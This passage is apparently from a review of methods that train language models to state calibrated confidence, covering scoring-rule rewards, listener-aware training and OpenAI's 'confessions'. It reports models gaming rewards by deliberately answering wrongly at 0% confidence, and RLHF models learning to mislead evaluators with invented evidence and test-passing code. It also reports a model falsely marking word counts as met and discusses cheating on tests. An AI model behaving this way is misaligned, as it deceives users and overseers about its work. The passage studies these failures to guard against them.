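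Later experiments avoid this problem by keeping the answer the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer changed its score from five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and the one that led a major benchmark at the time. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

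Fein and colleagues partly corrected this bias without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, much as Miao and Ungar did for stated confidence. Removing the component along that direction before the model computed its score reduced the bias in all five models.

Numerical confidence has the same problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to replies that human raters had already chosen or rejected. Reward models favored replies with high scores, whether raters had chosen or rejected them, so an assistant could raise its reward by always stating high confidence.

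Dropping hedges matters because readers take plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game like the one in *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues found that 25 players relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. The players relied on hedged statements about 10% of the time.

Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether the assistant had been right. In one group, the assistant gave five wrong answers emphatically in the first 20 rounds. Players in that group made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterward, although the assistant's wording now matched its accuracy. Players whose assistant had hedged on five right answers recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the evidence for a difference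 in recovery is only suggestive.

### A reward that is highest for honest confidence

If a program can check the answer, developers don't need a reward model, and they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then earns the same reward as declining to answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is the Brier score for a single answer:

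$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

At 100% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. At 50%, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward, $p^2$, by stating the true probability. The table shows the expected rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

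| Stated confidence | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.20 by claiming certainty. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases. The model still has a reason to give its best answer, because accurately stated confidence earns $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.09 on average.

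### Better calibration at little cost in accuracy

Damani and colleagues started from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model wrote its reasoning, its answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

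The table compares this training with training that rewards only correctness. The "new tasks" are question sets the model had not trained on, such as trivia and graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA | New tasks after HotpotQA | Mathematics | New tasks after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correctness only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy, confidence reward | 62.1% | 56.2% | 72.7% | 50.9% |
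| Calibration error, before training | 53 points | 40 points | 39 points | 45 points |
| Calibration error, correctness only | 37 points | 46 points | 26 points | 49 points |
| Calibration error, confidence reward | 3 points | 21 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| AUROC, correctness only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| AUROC, confidence reward | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kinds of question each model was trained on. On new tasks, calibration error was about half as large as after correctness-only training, but at 21 to 25 points it was still large.

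Much of the gain came from lowering confidence across all answers. A model that got 62% of the HotpotQA questions right and gave 62% confidence every time would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The model trained only on correctness scored 0.37 and the one trained with the confidence reward scored 0.21, so constant confidence would have achieved most of the improvement. The rise in AUROC shows that the model also got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

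The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. The model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 37 points on HotpotQA, and asking it to analyze its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34. A model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 9 points even without the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

The model's confidence figures were not always consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across several sampled replies to the same question, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks. A user who asked twice could get two incompatible answers, both with high confidence.

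The method also worked on two other small models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 36 to 23 points. In a later comparison, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found a larger loss of accuracy. Relative to correctness-only training, the confidence reward lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1.

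The results on new tasks are also less encouraging. After training with the confidence reward, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 20 points, compared with 50 after correctness-only training, but its AUROC was just 0.54. The model expressed less confidence overall, but its confidence wasn't much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Lee and Lee propose a variant in which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is correct, training penalizes any gap between the model's confidence in the reasoning and in the answer. When the answer is wrong, training penalizes confidence in the reasoning as well. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on new tasks to 16 points, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses separate training objectives for reasoning and confidence estimation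 to avoid the trade-off, and reports better calibration with similar or higher accuracy.

A developer can also apply the Brier score without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to reduce the expected squared error of its stated confidence, calculated from the probability the model gives each possible figure from 0% to 100%. Averaged over five sets of questions, calibration error fell from 28 to 11 points for one small model, from 38 to 29 for a second and from 44 to 19 for a third. Although the training used only percentages, the models' "high", "medium" and "low" labels also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

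### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

A model can make a perfectly accurate statement of confidence by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. If the Brier score were the only reward, this would be the best strategy, because it would get 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would get −0.24 on average. With the reward above, a deliberate error still gets 0, but an honest attempt with any chance of success gets more than that on average.

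When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

Under some scoring rules, a deliberate error can still have a higher expected score than an honest answer, even with a point added for correctness. A scoring rule is "proper" if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic rule is also proper. For a stated confidence of $q$, it gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The table shows an honest model's expected score under three rules, each with one point added for a correct answer. A deliberate error at 0% confidence scores 0 under all three.

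| True chance of being right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, counted double | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic rule | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

If the Brier score counts double, a model gets more reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 65%.

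In general, let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for stating $p$ when the answer is right, $S(p,0)$ the penalty when it is wrong, and $\lambda$ the bonus for a correct answer. A better answer always earns at least as much as a worse one if

$$\lambda \ge S(p,1) - S(p,0) \quad \text{for every } p$$

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic rule, the right-hand side is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough unless the developer also prevents the model from stating confidence very close to 0%.

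*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit this in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
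| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the double Brier score reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, where an honest attempt is more likely to earn less than a deliberate error. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier score and the logarithmic rule both reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on easier mathematics, doubling the Brier score made hardly any difference, and Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they used the logarithmic rule on HotpotQA. Even when a flawed reward favors deliberate errors, a model may not discover this during training.

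Tan and colleagues call this behavior hacking, although it is not always dishonest. One of their models learned to reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and many users would prefer that to a guess. However, the formula for these rewards determines when the model gives up, without a developer deciding how much risk users should take.

They also designed rewards that keep the incentive to answer correctly but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 compared with stating 60%, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. With the Brier score, both lower it by 0.04.

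Models trained with such rewards tended to lean in the intended direction, so a developer could favor caution where errors are especially harmful. The penalty for overconfidence can also make learning harder. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B solved 33% of the easiest problems in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% after training that rewarded only correctness.

### A reward based on how much risk users accept

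Users differ in how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, represent this as a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, as in the coding contracts with a $3 penalty, so the model should withhold an answer with a 60% chance of being right. At a threshold of 50%, it should give that answer.

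The researchers first put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model based on it, but the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold. The model also abstained too often, even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Kumaran and colleagues had similar trouble getting models to follow a confidence threshold.

In the second version, the model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and a separate rule withholds the answer if $q$ is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for a withheld one, then averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a correct answer, this gives

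$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

For a wrong answer, the first integral is negative and the total is $-q^2$. These are the rewards Damani and colleagues use, since $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q-q^2$. Their formula therefore also measures the average benefit to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from "answer anything" to "answer only if certain". A developer of a medical assistant could give more weight to cautious users, which would produce a different reward formula.

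Wu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They tested it on 100 very hard competition-style problems and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard mathematics** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 63 points | 0.72 |
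| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 56 points | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 18 points | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16 points | 0.71 |
| **Obscure facts** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 6.2% | 82 points | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 5.8% | 46 points | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 10 points | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence and not specially trained for this test. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new subjects. The results on factual questions only partly support this. The model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but its calibration error was 46 points at 6% accuracy, so its average stated confidence was still around 50%. Wu and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar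 error, but an error that large is poor calibration for either model.

They also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer. One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get the overall confidence. A ten-step solution with 80% on every step then gets 11% overall, which may be about right for the whole solution but doesn't show where the mistake is. The other version used the lowest step's confidence, so the model could only give 11% overall by giving 11% to a particular step. This version was better at separating right steps from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74. Marking the step with the lowest confidence might help readers decide what to check more than the word-by-word shading that raised agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

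### Questions without a checkable answer

The calibration rewards require a grader to mark every answer right or wrong. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference, so a model that gave a correct answer in different words received the penalty for an error. The model therefore learns to predict the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true.

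A developer can check the statements in a longer factual text one by one. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve confidence estimates in such texts, but leaves creative writing, code and translation to future work. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise excludes subjective advice, creative writing and claims whose truth changes over time. A developer can't grade advice about whether to leave a job against an answer key, and it isn't clear what "70% confident" would mean in that advice. The model could still give calibrated confidence for the factual claims within its advice, such as how much notice the law requires.

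Leng and colleagues avoid the need for an answer key by using human preferences. In one method, they retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. In the other, they score the reply without its confidence figure and then adjust that score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the reply, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Both methods reduced calibration error on standard tests without a general loss of accuracy.

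One weakness of this formula is that the reward is linear in $s$, so the model does best by stating 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. Unlike the Brier score, the formula never makes an intermediate figure such as 60% the best one to state. Any reward based on preferences also trains the model to predict how much people will like a reply, so the model could state high confidence in flattering but wrong advice.

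### Whether users would accept fewer errors

None of these training experiments tested the resulting models on people. They measured calibration, discrimination and accuracy, which describe the model's output but not how people use it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also argues that calibration is often not enough to assess the risk of overreliance.

Calibrated confidence doesn't help a user who accepts every answer. Out of 100 HotpotQA questions, that user would accept about 37 wrong answers from the model rewarded only for correctness and 38 from the calibrated one.

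Experiments with other systems give some reason to expect a benefit. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In the city-photo experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, people gained more from a calibrated AI than from an overconfident one. But some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage meant the share of an answer that was accurate, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that a precise number may invite too much trust even when it is well calibrated on average.

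Assistants usually express doubt in words, so a developer would have to translate the model's numerical confidence into wording that readers understand, or train the model on how listeners respond to its answers. A direct test would give people the same questions with answers from a model before and after calibration training, and count how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject.

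## Training a model on how a listener will take its answer

Calibration rewards score the confidence figure that a model states, but users also judge a reply by its tone and detail. In *LACIE* ("Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence"), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on how a listener would take the whole reply, then tested one of them on people. Explicit confidence is a figure or a phrase such as "I'm very sure". Implicit confidence comes from cues such as an authoritative tone, or a made-up memory of seeing the film a user asks about.

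### Ten replies to each question

The method uses one model as a speaker and another as a listener:

1. The speaker, the small open model Mistral-7B, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. Its instructions ask for a sentence or two that reflects how confident it is and why.
2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short final answer from each reply, and a program compares it with the answer key.
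3. The program hides that answer, so that "I'm sure it's Neptune" becomes "I'm sure it's [hidden]".
4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads the reply. Its instructions are to pretend it knows nothing about the world and to accept the answer if it sounds confident.
5. A reply counts as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it is above 0.66, the median for the training data.

Hiding the answer matters because a listener that could see it accepted most answers that the same model had written, even though it was told to consider only the phrasing.

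### How the replies rank

The researchers rank each reply by whether it was right and whether the listener accepted it:

$$U(\text{right, accepted}) = U(\text{wrong, rejected}) > U(\text{right, rejected}) > U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

Suppose the question is which planet the moon Triton orbits. The answer is Neptune. Four of the ten replies might look like this:

| | Reply | Answer | Listener | Rank |
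|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It's Neptune. Voyager 2 photographed Triton in 1989." | Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| B | "Maybe Uranus? I'm really just guessing." | Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
| C | "Possibly Neptune, but I don't know much about moons." | Right | Rejects | Third |
| D | "Definitely Saturn. I remember it from astronomy class." | Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

These replies form six kinds of pair. A and B tie, and each of the other five kinds has a preferred reply. The researchers used 2,757 pairs of each of these five kinds, 13,785 in total, for direct preference optimization. This method trains the model to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

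Ranking C above D is cautious because it treats overreliance as worse than underreliance. Ranking B above C is stranger, since it puts a hesitant wrong answer above a hesitant right one. This makes hesitation a clearer sign of error, but a model could also reach the top rank on every question by deliberately answering wrongly and sounding unsure. A reward based only on the Brier score has the same flaw, and models trained with it stopped giving useful answers. LACIE's models didn't stop giving useful answers, probably because they learned from a fixed set of earlier replies and couldn't find this strategy by trial and error.

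### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models and tested them on 1,000 new trivia questions, again using Mistral-7B as the listener. For comparison, they also trained each model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, regardless of the listener. AUROC here measures how well the listener's probability of accepting a reply separates right answers from wrong ones.

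| | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, untrained | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| AUROC, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Accepted answers that were right, untrained | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Accepted answers that were right, correctness only | 63% | 63% | 78% |
| Accepted answers that were right, LACIE | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Abstained, untrained | 0.8% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
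| Abstained, correctness only | 8.9% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Abstained, LACIE | 25.3% | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The listener's calibration error also fell, by about 8 points on average. But the table covers "base" models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The results were less consistent for the chat versions, which are closer to what people use. For the chat version of Llama3-8B, AUROC was 0.72 with LACIE and 0.71 with correctness-only training. But the listener accepted 83% of the right answers with LACIE, compared with 56% with correctness-only training.

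The rise in abstention is surprising because every reply in the training data contained an answer. The trained models seem to have generalized from sounding unsure when wrong to saying "I don't know". They tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. Untrained Mistral-7B was right on 33.4% of the questions that the trained version declined and 61.6% of those it answered. Out of every 100 questions, abstaining avoided about 17 wrong answers and lost about 8 right ones.

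Abstention may also explain much of the gain in AUROC. The researchers excluded abstentions from the calibration error, but they don't mention excluding them from the AUROC. In the extreme case, where the AUROC counts each abstention as a wrong answer and the listener scored them all below every right answer, Mistral-7B's 0.74 would correspond to only about 0.52 on the questions it did answer. The AUROC can therefore rise a lot without any improvement in tone.

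The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Judge models rated 27% of Mistral-7B's replies truthful before training, 39% after correctness-only training and 55% after LACIE. The share they rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. A reply of "I don't know" normally counts as uninformative, so declining to answer can explain only about 9 of the 28 points gained in truthfulness.

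### A test with five people

The researchers then replaced the simulated listener with five people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They selected 100 trivia questions, half of which Mistral-7B had answered correctly without LACIE training, and showed people either that model's reply or the LACIE-trained version's. The replies were presented as a teammate's answers in a game. People accepted or rejected each one and were not allowed to look anything up.

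Participants earned a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong answer, and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. Their pay did not depend on their score. The researchers excluded 21 replies from the untrained model and 22 from the trained one because the participant already knew the answer. The totals and scores below are calculated from the published counts.

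| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Score in the game | 6 | 33.5 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, down from 32 to 17, a statistically significant drop. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, fell from 76% to 41%. People rejected one more right answer than before, so underreliance did not increase significantly. But with only 37 right answers from each model, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of right answers accepted could easily have gone undetected.

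This test counts what people accepted before and after training, which has not been done for the calibration rewards. It is very small, and its 157 judgments are not independent because they came from only five people. To qualify, people had to respond as expected to four practice replies, two confident and two clearly unsure. The test may therefore have selected people who judge by tone, as the listener model did.

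The human test also had no group that saw replies from the model trained only on correctness, so it shows that LACIE's training helped these people but not how much of the benefit came from using a listener in training. The published counts don't separate hesitant wrong answers from replies of "I don't know", which give people no answer to accept.

### Why the target is the listener's belief

A reader can misjudge how likely an answer is to be correct even when the model's stated confidence is calibrated. If a model states 60% confidence but adds a vivid explanation, the reader may end up 90% sure. If the answer was wrong, LACIE's training would penalize that reply whatever confidence it stated, because the listener accepted the answer.

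Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, make this idea into a definition. A model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs, had a simulated reader use each paragraph to answer a related question, and rewarded the model with

$$R = \log f(y)$$

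where $f(y)$ is the probability the reader gives to the true answer $y$. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A and a 40% chance of having condition B. A note that leads a doctor to give them exactly those probabilities earns −0.67 on average. A note that makes the doctor 95% sure of A, with 5% left for B, earns −1.23.

This reward avoids LACIE's loophole because the model earns nothing for a hesitant wrong answer unless the reader also gives some probability to the right answer. Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the resulting model than with one trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies to people who depend entirely on the text.

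*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead trains a model to express its internal confidence. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers disagreed, and trained the model on sentences that expressed that much doubt. They rejected preference training because they wanted the model to express its own uncertainty rather than a preferred tone. However, a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, and this training would then teach it to sound certain.

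In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also aim mainly to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence, but their reward includes correctness and calibration. Another model then turns the trained model's confidence figures into hedges suited to the context. In a human evaluation, these hedges beat those of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Readers may like a hedge without acting on it, so this result doesn't show that they would accept fewer errors.

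### Acceptance without correctness

LACIE requires an answer key as well as a listener. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models using rewards that approximated human approval, without checking whether the answers were right. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

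After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65% afterward. With ten minutes per program, the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

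LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener accepts below every other outcome, so its training discourages such answers wherever an answer key exists, as it does for trivia. A company that trained an assistant on whether users accepted its advice about a career change would have no answer key, so its training would be more like that of Wen and colleagues.

### Whether a model can stand in for a person

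The human test suggests that a simulated listener can be good enough, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept and, in another role, wrong solutions that would fool it. Both effects carried over to people with limited time, who became better at judging the correct solutions and worse at judging the wrong ones as training went on.

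But simulated users matched real ones poorly in a direct comparison. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the trivia game from *REL-A.I.*, in which players see only the opening words of an answer. People had relied on strongly confident phrases 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. A later version of the Mistral-7B model that LACIE used as its listener did so 8% to 30% of the time. Across all subjects and levels of confidence, its rates differed from the human ones by 38 percentage points on average. The closest match, from a small model playing users with different habits, was still off by 20 points.

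Because LACIE splits the replies at the listener's median score, a listener that is far too skeptical still produces the right pairs if it ranks the replies correctly. Mistral-7B usually relied more on confident phrases than on doubtful ones. But where its reliance clearly differed between subjects, it relied more on answers about religion, law or philosophy, whereas people had relied more on those about mathematics. A speaker trained on such a listener could learn to sound too sure in some subjects and too hesitant in others. Wang and Hu did not test any leading commercial models, which might do better.

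How listeners take expressions of confidence also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual participants relied less on confident phrases in German than in English, but relied more on both confident and doubtful phrases in Japanese than in English. A speaker model trained on one English-language listener would therefore need to be tested again in each language.

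Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent these differences by giving each reply a range of perceived confidence instead of a single figure. Two phrases might both average 70%, for example, but one might mean about 70% to everyone while the other means 50% to half of the readers and 90% to the rest. Without changing the speaker model, the method corrects the average using past accuracy, looks up hedges with a similar average and spread, and has another model rewrite the reply. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but the readers used to build the list of hedges were language models.

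### When an authoritative tone is wrong

LACIE teaches models to sound more confident as well as less confident. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues coded 100 replies by hand and found that the trained model hedged and abstained more when it was wrong, and gave more detail when it was right. Some of its confident answers were brusque. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that users may find this tone annoying.

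Wrong answers stated confidently are the greater danger. If users learn that the assistant hedges when it doesn't know, they have good reason to accept whatever it says without hedging, including its remaining errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant with a perfect record was more persuasive when it then gave a wrong answer. LACIE's participants were not shown the correct answers during the game, so the test could not detect such an effect.

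The training also checks only the short answer. A reply that gives the right planet but supports it with an invented memory or a false date ranks as high as one with true details, and if the invention persuades the listener, it ranks above a plainer reply that the listener rejected. The training therefore rewards convincing detail whether or not it is true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and inconsistencies within an explanation each reduced reliance on wrong answers. If training removed those inconsistencies to make answers more convincing, listeners could lose a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

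Nobody has shown how large these risks are in current assistants. LACIE's models date from 2023 and 2024, and only the smallest, which had no chat training, was tested with human listeners. Newer models make fewer mistakes on trivia, but their confident errors may be harder to spot.

### Training on recorded human decisions

A more recent method replaces the imagined listener with one based on people's real choices. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each post with hints about what to look for. The hints came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time.

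The researchers used these decisions to train a small network that predicts how likely people are to call a post AI-written, given the post and the hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model from 2026, to write better hints, with the reward

$$r = \max(1 + \log q,\ -5)$$

where $q$ is the predicted chance that a person will decide correctly. Hints that would leave people at 50% earn 0.31, while those that would raise them to 90% earn 0.89.

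In a randomized experiment, 693 people judged new posts with hints from one of four trained models. Their estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the model trained by the new method, 55.1% with the one trained on decisions Qwen 3.6 made when told to act as a person, and 51.0% with the one trained on an AI judge's preferences between hints. The simulated participants had been right 76.4% of the time, far more often than real ones. A simulated listener that can already recognize AI writing is a poor guide to which hints help someone who can't, much as LACIE's listener was a poor judge of tone until the researchers hid the answer.

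The hints did not state a verdict, but their wording could imply one. For the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while one about informal language suggests a person. The trained model may have learned to pass on its own verdict indirectly, which would mislead people whenever that verdict was wrong. Shu and colleagues did not include a group that simply saw the model's verdict and confidence.

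The task also differs from LACIE's because the hints describe the post, not the model's own certainty. A developer could apply the same procedure to hedges by recording which hedged answers people accept, training a network to predict those choices, and rewarding replies that lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. That would require thousands of human decisions about answers whose correctness the developer already knows.

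## Training a model to report its own shortcuts and guesses

The training methods described so far all change the reply the user reads. That reply has to meet many goals at once, and admitting a guess can count against it. In December 2025, OpenAI published a different approach. A version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and then writes a separate report on where the answer fell short. OpenAI calls this report a confession.

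### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the procedure. Once the model has answered, a system message asks it for a report with three parts:

- a list of the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one
- a list of uncertainties and difficult judgment calls

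In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if the counts were right. In its confession, it reported that it had described the sport as asked but had not kept to the word counts.

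During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

### Why the two rewards are separate

Suppose a model earns a point for a program that passes some tests, and it cheats by writing code that only works on those tests. If it lost the point for admitting this, it would do best to keep quiet. If the program and the admission are rewarded separately, it keeps the point and earns more for admitting that it cheated. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained.

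Separate rewards don't guarantee honesty, because the model could try to fool the confession's grader too. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to score well. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance. Cheating pays better in the main answer. In the confession, a denial might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can instead admit to cheating and show how it did it, which is easy to check. Honesty is the better strategy if

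$$\Pr(\text{grader accepts a true admission}) > \Pr(\text{grader accepts a false denial})$$

The grader can therefore be easy to fool, as long as it recognizes true admissions more often than it accepts false denials. Unlike the confidence rewards that Damani and colleagues tested, it also doesn't need an answer key, so a developer could add confessions to almost any training task.

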